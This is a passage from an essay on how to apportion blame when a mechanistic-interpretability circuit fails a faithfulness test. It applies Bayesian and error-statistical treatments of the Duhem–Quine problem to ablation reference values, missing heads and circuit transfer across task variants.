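In a smaller example, the hypothesis H is the conjunction of three independent claims, C1, C2 and C3, each being the claim that a particular head belongs to a circuit. Each has a credence of 0.9, so H has a credence of about 0.73. A is the claim that the reference value is suitable. It is independent of H and has a credence of 0.7. Together, H and A entail that the circuit on its own will keep at least half of the model's logit difference.

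When the researcher runs the test, the circuit assigns the higher logit to the wrong name. She gives this result a probability of 0.5 if the reference value is unsuitable, because the value may put the remaining heads into states they never reach in normal use. If the reference value is suitable and only H is false, she gives the result a probability of 0.1, because a circuit with one wrong head will usually still favour the correct name.

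The table shows the two steps of the calculation separately. The first step rules out H and A both being true, which is all Strevens's formula does. The second takes into account which failure occurred.

| What is true | Before | After the refutation alone | Probability of the result | After the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and A | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only H | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Only A | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
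| Neither | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

By Strevens's formula, H falls from 0.73 to 0.45 and A from 0.70 to 0.39. Each component claim falls from 0.90 to 0.80, so its probability of being false doubles. By the standard formula, H falls only to 0.65 and each component claim to 0.87, while A falls to 0.11. The second step helps H because this failure is five times as probable when the reference value is unsuitable as when only H is mistaken.

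A different failure could have shifted the blame towards H. Suppose the circuit had favoured the correct name, but with less than half of the model's logit difference. H and A together rule out this result too. Assume its probability is 0.1 if the reference value is unsuitable and 0.5 if only H is false.

| What the researcher learns | H | Each component claim | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
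| Only that the test failed | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| The circuit favoured the wrong name | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| The circuit favoured the correct name by too little | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

In the last row, A is more probable than before the test, even though the test refuted the conjunction of H and A. Strevens's formula gives the same values for both kinds of failure. These values are correct for someone who knows only that the test failed, because the two kinds of failure have a combined probability of 0.6 whenever H and A aren't both true. So a researcher who records only "pass" or "fail" may lose the most useful evidence about where the fault lies.

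Before dividing the blame, a researcher should remove every claim that the prediction didn't need. Suppose C3 is instead a claim about a head's role, which has no effect on the score. The test then refutes only the conjunction of C1, C2 and A. The formula lowers C1 and C2 to 0.77 and A to 0.31, and leaves C3 at 0.90. Including C3 would have doubled her doubt about that role, even though the test provided no evidence about it.

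### Fitelson and Waterman's criticism

Fitelson and Waterman (2005), in *Bayesian Confirmation and Auxiliary Hypotheses Revisited*, argued that Strevens's approach relies on a much stronger idealization than it seems to. His formula gives the true posterior of H only if

$$P(E \mid H \wedge \neg A) = P(E \mid \neg H)$$

The result must be as probable when H is true and A is false as it is when H is false. Under Dorling's simplifying assumption, this means that r is 1. How far credence in H falls then depends on the credence in A, and not on the factor Dorling considered most important, how well the rivals of H account for E. Dorling had derived the same values for crucial experiments in which nearly all the credence in rivals belongs to theories that predict the observed result.

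Applied to Dorling's example of the Moon, the two formulas disagree about which claim is in more trouble:

| Newton's theory before | Auxiliary before | Theory, standard | Auxiliary, standard | Theory, Strevens | Auxiliary, Strevens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

The standard formula assigns most of the blame to the auxiliary assumption in every row, while Strevens's formula assigns most of it to whichever claim was less probable at the start.

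Strevens replied, also in 2005, that using the partial posterior to isolate one effect of the evidence doesn't imply that there are no others. In 2007, Fitelson and Waterman published a rejoinder, *Comparative Bayesian Confirmation and the Quine–Duhem Problem*. They found the reply useful but thought it left their main worries unanswered. Those worries were about comparisons, such as whether E counts more heavily against H or against A. As the table shows, the partial posterior can't be trusted to answer that question correctly when r is far from 1.

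Strevens's formula is still exactly right about the effect of learning only that a conjunction is false, and it is a reasonable first estimate for a researcher who has no idea whether a bad circuit or a bad reference value would better explain the score. But if she does have some idea, she should use it, because she ultimately wants to know how much to believe each claim given all her evidence. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* (2024), which compares the two solutions, also favors Dorling's. The Newstein example is a good reason to report the two steps separately, as in the first table for the failed circuit test, but not a reason to stop after the first step.

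### Low scores that don't refute

Real faithfulness tests seldom strictly refute anything, because H and A don't entail an exact score. Even a correct circuit could do badly on an unlucky sample of prompts. A low score is improbable but not impossible if H and A are both true, so some credence in their conjunction remains.

Strevens's formula for successes also covers this case, with A added to the conjunction. The new credence in a claim is a weighted average of 1 and the credence it would have after a refutation, and the weight on 1 is the credence that remains in the conjunction. In the next table, the starting credences are those from the three-head example, and a low score has a probability of 0.6 if H and A aren't both true. Only the probability of a low score if both are true varies.

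| Probability of a low score if H and A are true | H and A together | H | Each component claim | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (refutation) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 (no evidence) | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

A failure that would be rare for a correct circuit comes close to a refutation, while a low score that a correct circuit would often get is weak counterevidence. The formula is again only a first step. If some low scores are more typical of an unsuitable reference value and others of a wrong circuit, the researcher needs a separate likelihood for each combination of H and A.

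To use either formula, she has to decide what a correct circuit should score before she sees the result. The IOI circuit's resample-ablation score of 0.644 would be strong evidence against the conjunction if correct circuits rarely scored below 0.8, but hardly any evidence if they often scored around 0.6. Nobody has tested enough known-correct circuits to say which is true for a model like GPT-2 small.

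### When the same method found and tested the circuit

So far, H and A have been independent. This was plausible for the Moon, because whether tidal friction is large doesn't depend on whether Newton's theory is true. Dorling thought that in every realistic example he had examined, defining the auxiliary assumption carefully enough would make it independent of the theory.

This is harder to achieve for circuits. A researcher may use mean ablation both to find important heads and to test the finished circuit. If the mean is an unsuitable reference value, it can spoil the final test, but it may also have led her to choose the wrong heads. Learning that the mean is unsuitable should therefore lower her credence in the component claims, even before she considers the circuit's score.

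Suppose each component claim has a credence of 0.96 if mean ablation is suitable (A) and 0.76 if it isn't. Since A has a credence of 0.7, each claim still starts at 0.90. The claims are otherwise independent, and the likelihoods are the same as in the three-head example.

| | H and A independent | Same method found and tested the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| H before the test | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| H after the refutation alone | 0.45 | 0.35 |
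| A after the refutation alone | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| H after the circuit favours the wrong name | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| A after the circuit favours the wrong name | 0.11 | 0.05 |

When H and A were independent, blaming the reference value largely protected H. Here, the result counts even more against the reference value, yet H is now more likely false than true. Anyone who defends the circuit by blaming mean ablation must also give up some of the evidence for the circuit. If she later proved that mean ablation was unsuitable, her credence in H would return to 0.73 in the independent case but reach only 0.44 here.

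Defining A more narrowly, as Dorling suggests, doesn't necessarily help. A researcher could restrict it to the claim that mean ablation is suitable for the test prompts. But if she found the heads using similar prompts, mean ablation is likely to be unsuitable for both sets for the same reason. Evidence that doesn't come from ablation helps much more. The evidence from the name movers' weights would still hold if mean ablation turned out to be useless. The evidence for the backup heads comes largely from knockouts, so it depends more on mean ablation being suitable. Because one figure for the whole hypothesis hides these differences, the researcher should ask how much she would still believe each claim if the auxiliary assumption were false.

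### Are the numbers arbitrary?

All these results depend on credences that a researcher has to supply. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, compares Dorling's task to a homework assignment in which the student already knows the answer and has to find probabilities that lead to it. Swapping the theory and the auxiliary assumption throughout the calculation puts the blame on the theory instead. Mayo argues that the calculation can therefore reconstruct what scientists concluded but doesn't show that they were right, because someone still has to justify the probabilities.

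She also doubts particular numbers. A credence of 0.9 in Newton's theory leaves only 0.1 for all its rivals, including those nobody has thought of, and the philosopher Abner Shimony had advised scientists to leave more probability for them. The astronomers in Dorling's example also knew beforehand how the Moon moved, so to avoid giving the observation a probability of 1, Dorling has to imagine how they would have bet on it before they knew.

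Dorling replies in part that the auxiliary assumption still takes most of the blame when its starting credence is anywhere from a little below 0.5 to about 0.99. This answers the objection that he chose convenient starting credences, but not Mayo's reversal, which also changes the likelihoods. The value of r is itself an estimate of how astronomers divided their credence among Newton's rivals. If r were 1, credence in Newton's theory would fall from 0.9 to 0.78, which is no longer negligible.

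Another reply is that a researcher makes a judgement even if she leaves out the numbers. To blame the reference value, she must think that it was doubtful, or that the result was more likely with a bad reference value than with a bad circuit. If she writes down her probabilities, a colleague can object to the one he finds implausible. Mayo isn't impressed, since Duhem had already said that such a conclusion is only as good as the physicist's confidence in the other assumptions. But the calculation in the mean ablation example adds something to Duhem's remark. It showed that blaming the reference value doesn't fully restore confidence in the circuit, which is easy to miss without numbers.

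Some of the probabilities for circuits could also come from experiments. In a compiled transformer, researchers could damage the correct circuit in a known way, or deliberately choose a bad reference value, and count how often each error produces a given score. Those counts would give estimates of the likelihoods, and other researchers could check them. The counts wouldn't provide a starting credence in a newly proposed circuit, and compiled transformers may be poor guides to trained ones.

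### Sober's likelihoods without priors

Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, tries to divide the blame without starting credences, because he thinks one person's subjective credences can't give anyone else a reason to blame one claim rather than the other. His method only compares how probable different combinations of claims make the result.

His example is a tuberculosis test on a man called Newman. The test kit came from one of two companies, in Madison or Middleton, but nobody knows which. Each company has tried its kit on 1,000 people with the disease and 1,000 without it. These are the resulting estimates of the probability of a positive result:

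| | Madison kit | Middleton kit |
|---|---|---|
| Newman has tuberculosis | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Newman doesn't have tuberculosis | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Let H be the claim that Newman is healthy and A the claim that the kit came from Madison. Together they make a negative result almost certain, but the result is positive. This strongly favours tuberculosis, by about 500 to 1 if the kit came from Madison and about 200 to 1 if it came from Middleton. The result is only weak evidence about the kit, and which kit it favours depends on whether Newman is ill. If he is, it very slightly favours Madison, and if he isn't, it favours Middleton by 5 to 2. So the failed prediction counts heavily against H but hardly bears on A. Sober concludes that holism is false, whether it is the view that evidence never bears on single claims or the view that it must affect all of them equally.

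The same comparison is possible for a circuit if the researcher states a definite alternative to each claim. Suppose the alternative to a three-head circuit is a circuit with a particular fourth head. The alternative to a suitable reference value is one that also removes the information that a name should come next. With invented probabilities for the result that the circuit favours the wrong name:

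| | Suitable reference value | Value that removes too much |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Four heads | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The result favours the hypothesis that the reference value is unsuitable by 25 to 1 if the circuit has three heads, and by 5.5 to 1 if it has four. It favours four heads over three by 5 to 1 if the reference value is suitable, but by only 1.1 to 1 if it isn't. So most of the blame belongs to the reference value, whatever anyone believed beforehand.

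However, these ratios don't determine what she should believe. If she had excellent grounds for putting the odds that the reference value was suitable at 99 to 1, she would still think it was probably suitable even after a ratio of 25 to 1 against it. Sober accepts this limit because he aims to measure what the evidence favours.

A more serious difficulty is that the method needs hypotheses specific enough to give the result a definite probability. "The circuit is wrong" isn't specific enough, because it covers a huge number of rival circuits that would lead to different scores. To give it a likelihood, the researcher must average over those rivals and weight each by its prior probability, but Sober wanted to avoid using priors. Parts of the IOI hypothesis are vague enough to cause the same problem even if the hypothesis is true. For hypotheses with adjustable parameters, Sober suggests comparing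 estimates of how well they would predict new data. This needs no priors, but it no longer measures how probable the hypotheses make the result.

Scientists also often state an alternative to only one of the claims. Adams and Le Verrier proposed no rival to Newton's theory, so their calculation couldn't count for or against it. Wang and colleagues likewise added backup heads to their hypothesis but kept the claim that the name movers copy names. Sober thinks a solution to Duhem's problem only has to compare the alternatives once someone has proposed them, and doesn't have to advise scientists on which claim to replace.

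His method works best when scientists have measured how reliable a test is before they apply it to an unknown case. Galileo pointed his telescope at flags on distant ships and inscriptions on buildings, and checked what he saw by other means. When he later saw moons around Jupiter, the observation was strong evidence about Jupiter and almost none about the telescope. Compiled transformers could be used to check ablation methods in the same way. Sober notes that Galileo's contemporaries could reasonably wonder whether a telescope that worked across a harbour would also work for planets. One could similarly wonder whether an ablation method that works on a compiled transformer with a handful of heads would also work on GPT-2 small.

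## Which further tests can pin a failure on one part?

After one failed test, a researcher can only divide the blame among the claims the test relied on. To narrow it down, she can run a second test that relies on some, but not all, of those claims.

### Overlapping failures

In this illustration, three component claims (C1, C2 and C3) and two auxiliary assumptions (A1 and A2) are independent, and each has a credence of 0.9. One test relies on C1, C3 and A1, and another relies on C2, C3 and A2. Each test is certain to succeed if all three things it relies on are true, and fails with probability 0.7 if any is false.

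| Results | C3 | C1 and A1, each | C2 and A2, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| First test fails | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Both tests fail | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| First fails, second succeeds | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

The first failure counts equally against C1, C3 and A1. After the second, C3 stands out, because if C3 is false, that one mistake accounts for both failures. If C3 is true, there must be two separate mistakes, one in each test:

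$$P(C_3 \mid \text{both fail}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.19^2}{0.9 \times 0.19^2 + 0.1} \approx 0.25$$

The second failure also raises the probability of C1 from 0.63 to 0.80, although the second test didn't rely on C1. C1 was in doubt only because something had to explain the first failure, and an error in C3 is now a better explanation.

This works only if the two tests have different auxiliary assumptions. If both rely on the same assumption A, C3 and A each stand at 0.50 after two failures, and the researcher can't tell which is at fault. This would happen if she repeated a faithfulness test on new prompts but kept the same ablation method.

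In the IOI circuit, C3 could be the claim that head 9.9 copies the name it attends to. The path-patching test of head 8.6 tests this claim, but also relies on the claim that head 8.6 steers head 9.9. Another test overwrites head 9.9's attention weights so that it attends to "John", and checks whether the answer shifts towards "John". This test doesn't depend on any claim about head 8.6, but it does depend on head 9.9 working normally when its attention is overwritten.

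Computer scientists have worked out the logic of such cases for faulty machines. Raymond Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987) starts with a description of how a device behaves when all its parts work. If the observed output contradicts this description, the parts used to derive the contradiction can't all be working. Reiter calls these parts a conflict set. A diagnosis is a set of parts that includes at least one member of every conflict set and would no longer do so if any part were dropped.

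One of his examples is a circuit of five logic gates that adds three bits. For the inputs 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum of 0 and a carry of 1, but it outputs the reverse. Two gates in a row produce the sum, so at least one of them is faulty. The wrong carry means that at least one of three gates is faulty, and the first of those two gates is among the three. A fault in that shared gate alone would explain both errors, while the alternatives each require two faults.

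In the illustration, the conflict sets are {C1, C3, A1} and {C2, C3, A2}. C3 is again a diagnosis on its own, and there are four others, each pairing C1 or A1 with C2 or A2. Reiter's theory identifies the diagnoses but doesn't assign them probabilities. With the credences above, it is nine times as probable that only C3 is false as that only the two members of any given pair are false.

An engineer who trusts the description of a device and looks for a broken part uses the same logic as an interpretability researcher who has a working network and looks for a mistake in her description of it. But conflict sets require a contradiction, and low faithfulness scores seldom strictly contradict anything, so in practice the researcher also needs probabilities.

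The philosopher Lindley Darden, in *Theory Change in Science* (1991), treats anomalies in scientific theories as problems of diagnosis too. On her account, scientists first check that the anomaly is real, then try to trace it to one component of the theory, and then change that component. If the theory describes a mechanism with successive stages, they can look for the first stage that doesn't go as predicted.

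Early geneticists faced this kind of problem with yellow mice. Lucien Cuénot reported in 1905 that he couldn't breed a pure yellow line, although by Mendel's theory a quarter of the offspring of two hybrid yellow mice should have been pure. He suggested that the failure occurred at fertilization, because sperm carrying the yellow factor don't fertilize eggs that carry it. William Castle and Clarence Little argued in 1910 that pure yellow embryos form but die. Three quarters of the offspring should be yellow if Cuénot was right, and two thirds if Castle and Little were. Castle and Little's counts were close to two thirds, which placed the failure in the embryo's development and left the rest of Mendel's theory intact.

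### Testing an auxiliary assumption on its own

Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, argues that scientists decide what to blame for a failure by testing the auxiliary assumption separately, not by consulting their degrees of belief. Mayo accepts Duhem's comparison of the physicist to a doctor but points out that a doctor can test for strep throat without listing every other illness that might cause the symptoms or estimating how probable each one is.

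Her standard is the severe test. A claim passes if the result fits it and the procedure would very probably have given a worse fit if the claim were false. This probability measures how reliably the procedure detects errors, and she assigns no probability to the claim.

To blame a failed prediction on a disturbing factor, a scientist needs a severe test of the claim that the factor was responsible. A large enough factor might explain the result, but in the actual experiment it may have been too small or had the wrong pattern of effects. One way to test this is to give the factor a good chance to produce the anomaly. If the anomaly doesn't appear, the scientist can't use that factor to excuse the hypothesis.

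Mayo's example is the solar eclipse of 1919. Starlight passing near the Sun bent by about the amount Einstein's theory predicted, twice what Newton's theory allowed. Newton's defenders proposed several other causes. One was that the Moon's shadow had cooled the air, which then acted as a lens. This would have required a sharp drop in temperature that nobody observed, and even under more favourable assumptions the effect was far too small.

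Einstein's supporters had an anomaly to explain as well. One set of photographic plates, taken at Sobral in Brazil, agreed with Newton's value. Arthur Eddington and others argued that the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror. The observers' notes recorded a serious change of focus. To calculate the deflection, the observers needed to know the change in scale between the eclipse plates and the comparison plates to within 0.03 mm. They didn't, so the plates were unusable. According to Mayo, this argument didn't depend on anyone's opinion of Einstein, and Newton's many defenders would have attacked it if they had found grounds to.

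A Bayesian can agree with almost all of this. A test's error rates are likelihoods, and a severe test is one whose likelihoods are far apart. In the earlier illustration, a three-head circuit favoured the wrong name, and A is the claim that the reference value is suitable. The researcher now checks the reference value separately. A suitable value passes with probability 0.9 and an unsuitable one with probability 0.05, whether or not H is true.

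| | H | A |
|---|---|---|
| After the circuit's failure | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| The reference value then passes its own check | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| The reference value then fails its own check | 0.72 | 0.01 |

Checking the reference value doesn't involve the circuit, but it largely settles what to blame for the failure. If the value passes, the fault probably lies in the circuit. Bayes' rule therefore supports Mayo's advice to test the auxiliary assumption.

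Mayo and a Bayesian would still disagree about what a pass means. Suppose only one in a hundred reference values of some kind is suitable. A value that passes this check is still only 15% likely to be suitable, because so many unsuitable ones pass by luck. Mayo would say that the claim that the value is suitable passed a fairly severe test, and a Bayesian would add that the claim is probably false. A researcher who knows the base rate should use it. But she often has no good estimate of it, and then the check's error rates may be the only probabilities she can defend.

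### Missing heads or an unsuitable reference value?

When a circuit scores badly, the fault may lie in the circuit or in the method of ablation. Miller and colleagues had shown by 2024 that the score depends on both, but their examples didn't give a way to tell which one caused a low score.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, had to decide which part of a proposed circuit was responsible for a failure. They studied how language models classify a sentence after seeing a dozen examples with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. On their account, middle-layer heads store, at each label, the class of the preceding sentence. At the end of the prompt, "reader" heads find the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy them, while "brake" heads push against the label the model saw last.

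The experiment measured performance by the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats (natural-log units). In Qwen3-4B, it kept 67 named heads at the last token and replaced the output of every other head there. The model processed all earlier tokens normally, so this tests only how the model reads the stored information, not how it stores it.

With averages over ordinary text as the reference value, the circuit's margin on prompts with rare words as labels went from 1.13 to −0.79. A random set of 67 heads scored −0.83, and keeping no heads scored −0.82. The test couldn't distinguish between the three, so the apparent failure didn't show that the circuit was missing important heads.

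This comparison alone doesn't show that the reference value caused the failure, because the named heads might have been no better than random ones. Gao and Gao had separate evidence against that. When they ablated twenty readers in the otherwise intact model, on prompts they hadn't used to select the heads, the margin fell by 0.74, while ablating twenty random heads hardly changed it. The ordinary-text averages were also 2.5 times as far from the heads' real outputs as averages over the task's own prompts were. Replacing about a thousand heads' outputs with such averages gave the last layers inputs unlike any they normally receive.

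Miller and colleagues were concerned with reference values that each test a circuit for a slightly different task. The averages from ordinary text didn't test a circuit for any task, since the choice of heads made no difference to the result.

When Gao and Gao switched to reference values from similar prompts, the named heads did better than random ones. At first, though, they matched the prompts incorrectly. Their data contained each prompt twice in a row, with two different pairs of labels, and they took replacement activations from the next prompt in the list. For arbitrary labels, the next prompt had the same sentences with the same classes, so the replacements contained helpful information that they were supposed to remove. An enlarged circuit of 79 heads seemed to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats on made-up labels like "foo". After they corrected the mistake, it did 0.28 nats worse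 than the intact model. So an unsuitable reference value can also make an incomplete circuit pass.

The next table shows the corrected results, using activations from other prompts as the reference value. The intact margins were 0.55 for made-up labels and 1.14 for rare words.

| Heads kept at the last token | Change in margin, made-up labels | Change in margin, rare words |
|---|---|---|
| 79 named heads | −0.28 | −0.47 |
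| Random set of about the same size | −0.65 | −0.98 |
| None | −0.69 | −0.95 |
| 189 named heads | +0.89 | +1.26 |
| Random set of the same size as the 189 | −0.64 | −0.98 |

Gao and Gao report that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. In the table, the heads keep 59% for rare words and 49% for made-up labels, or 77% and 60% when averages are the reference value. Unlike the test behind the first failure, the test that showed this shortfall could distinguish good sets of heads from bad ones, so missing heads became the better explanation.

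To find the missing heads, they first ablated the unnamed heads in one group of layers at a time to see where the loss occurred, then ablated each unnamed head in layers 20 to 27 on its own. For eight of these 223 heads, ablation lowered the margin by more than 0.03, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Four of the eight attended mostly to the labels, as reader heads do. On fresh prompts, ablating the other four together reduced performance on rare words by 0.25 nats, while ablating random sets of four did not reduce it. All eight heads are among the 79.

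With the eight heads added, the loss from ablating the remaining unnamed heads in these layers was 0.10 nats for rare words, down from 0.67. The reference value also appears to have been corrected between the two measurements, so the new heads may not account for the whole improvement. The test on fresh prompts is better evidence because only the heads changed in it.

Only one of the 640 heads in layers 0 to 19 passed the search's threshold, and adding the four with the largest effects didn't close the gap. The remaining loss seems to be the sum of hundreds of tiny effects. The fault here lies with the assumption that every contribution belongs to a head with an effect large enough to identify individually, not with the reference value or a particular missing head.

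The final circuit of 189 heads includes 110 more that were found using meaningful words as labels. The researchers call it complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, since ablating the leftover heads in the later layers no longer lowers the margin. Wang and colleagues, however, measure faithfulness by the size of the gap between circuit and model in either direction. That gap grew from 0.28 to 0.89 for made-up labels and from 0.47 to 1.26 for rare words. The larger circuit leaves out heads that normally suppress the answer, so its exclusion claim is still false.

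### Does the task have one mechanism?

A circuit can also fail because it is tested on prompts that the model handles differently from those used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* used 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. Each circuit was found on one variant and tested on another. It failed to transfer if it was less faithful than the second variant's own circuit by more than noise in the test prompts could explain.

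| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what a given box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

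A researcher who predicts that a circuit will transfer to a second variant relies on the component claims and on the assumption that the model uses one mechanism for both variants. The circuit's success on its own variant helps protect the component claims if transfer fails. For example, a researcher might have a credence of 0.75 in the component claims after that success, and 0.70 in the one-mechanism assumption. The probability that the circuit fails on the second variant is 0.1 if both are true and 0.8 if the mechanisms differ. It is 0.4 if there is one mechanism but some component claim is wrong, because the same faulty circuit did well enough on the first variant. After the circuit fails, the researcher's credence in the one-mechanism assumption falls from 0.70 to 0.34, while credence in the component claims falls only from 0.75 to 0.64.

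A failure on passive sentences counts much more directly against claims about components if those claims covered the whole task from the start. The failure is compatible with "Head X moves names in these active sentences", but it may refute "Head X moves names whenever the model identifies an indirect object".

Another experiment in the paper makes the one-mechanism assumption look especially weak. The researchers mixed addition problems with entity-binding prompts and searched for a single circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, this circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as that of the circuit found on each task separately. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55%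 only in the entity-binding circuit. High faithfulness on a set of prompts is therefore hardly any evidence that the model handles them all the same way.

A failure to transfer doesn't prove that there are two mechanisms, either. Each circuit contained only the top 5% of the model's connections. Two variants might share a mechanism but rely on some of its connections to different degrees, so a connection could be included in one circuit and left out of the other. The measure of noise also came from resampling the test prompts, so it doesn't cover differences that would arise from repeating the search. The overlap between circuits doesn't settle the matter, because its median was nearly the same for pairs with one-way transfer (0.55) and two-way transfer (0.54), where 1 means identical circuits. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred had a lower median overlap, 0.45, and are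 the best evidence for separate mechanisms.

For entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B, both overlap and transfer declined gradually as list positions got further apart. This looks more like a mechanism whose parts change in importance along the list than a switch between mechanisms. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by testing whether a component in both circuits plays the same role on both variants. If it does, the claim about that component is sound, and the error lies in how widely the circuit's list of components applies.

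### When may a failed circuit be rescued?

A researcher whose circuit fails a test can add a head, change the reference value or restrict the task. Philosophers call such a change ad hoc if its purpose is to accommodate the failure. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, points out that ad hoc changes include both great discoveries and embarrassments. Astronomers reconciled Newton's theory with observations by proposing an unseen planet, Neptune, which was later found. When an experiment by Michelson and Morley failed to detect the ether, the medium in which light waves were thought to travel, FitzGerald and Lorentz proposed electrical effects of exactly the size needed to hide it. Popper complained that their proposal merely restored agreement with the experiment, and physicists later abandoned the ether.

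Strevens developed his formula partly to deal with ad hoc auxiliary hypotheses. Under the formula, a refutation multiplies the credence in every alternative to A by 1/P(¬(H ∧ A)). This factor is large only if the researcher had been confident of both H and A.

Suppose an astronomer has a credence of 0.99 in Newton's theory and 0.8 in the assumption that no unknown planet disturbs Uranus. A failed prediction raises her credence in an unknown planet from 0.20 to 0.96, which gives her good reason to start looking for one. Now suppose a researcher has a credence of 0.3 in a circuit and 0.8 that her reference value is suitable. A failed prediction raises her credence that the reference value is unsuitable only from 0.20 to 0.26, and her credence in the circuit drops to 0.08, so she has little reason to defend the circuit by blaming the reference value.

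Gershman holds that "ad hoc" just describes a hypothesis that started out improbable but makes the data highly probable, and that whether it is a good one depends entirely on those two probabilities. His analysis also assumes that if the central hypothesis is true and the original auxiliary is false, the observed result was practically certain. He argues that people's everyday theories tend to work this way, which makes them hard to refute. This assumption is too strong for circuits because, as Mayo argues, many of the factors a researcher might blame couldn't have produced the particular result.

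How a researcher finds a repair matters too. Suppose the IOI circuit fails a test, and she tries adding each of the 118 remaining heads in turn. If all of them are irrelevant, but each has an independent 2% chance of lifting the score above the threshold, the probability that at least one does so is 0.91. The search would probably find a repair even if none of the heads belonged in the circuit, so Mayo would say that the repaired circuit hasn't passed a severe test.

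A Bayesian reaches a similar verdict through the starting credences. Suppose the researcher has a credence of 0.3 that exactly one head is missing, spread evenly over the 118 candidates, and 0.7 that none is. The missing head would repair the score with probability 0.9. If only one head repairs it, her credence that this head is the missing one rises from 0.003 to 0.14. If the same head then repairs the score on fresh prompts, where an irrelevant head would again have a 2% chance of doing so, her credence rises to 0.88. Adding a head is legitimate if the head passes a test that the researcher didn't use to select it.

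Gao and Gao met this standard for part of their first addition, since they tested four of the eight heads on fresh prompts and compared them with random heads. They had expected early heads to explain the remaining loss on rare words by carrying information about the type of label. When the attention patterns didn't fit, they dropped this idea and left the loss unexplained.

Narrowing the task is a different kind of change, because it weakens the hypothesis. A claim about active sentences is at least as probable as the same claim about all sentences, but it explains less and doesn't cover the prompts on which the circuit failed. Narrowing is reasonable if the researcher can describe the new boundary without mentioning the circuit's score, and if new prompts on both sides of the boundary behave as she would expect from the narrower claim. Removing the prompts that scored badly meets neither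 condition.

Gao and Gao narrowed one of their own claims after it failed a test. They had used prompts with twelve examples to fit a formula for how much attention each reader head pays to the matching labels. The formula predicted prompts with one label per class fairly well. For prompts with eighteen examples, they required a median error below 0.07 but got 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, so they restricted the formula to a fixed prompt length. The attention patterns supported this restriction independently of the size of the error. One reader head put 0.18 of its attention on the matching labels when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine, so the extra labels shared a nearly fixed amount. That explains why the formula predicted too much attention for over 90% of heads. But they noticed the pattern after the failure and can't yet say why the amount is fixed, so the explanation needs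 a test at another prompt length.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* proposes a systematic form of narrowing that groups prompts by which connections seem to matter for each one, then finds a circuit for every group. The researchers treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms and check whether the resulting circuits are faithful to different prompts. There must be far fewer groups than prompts. If each prompt had its own group, every prompt would have a faithful circuit, and no failure could count against any of the circuits.
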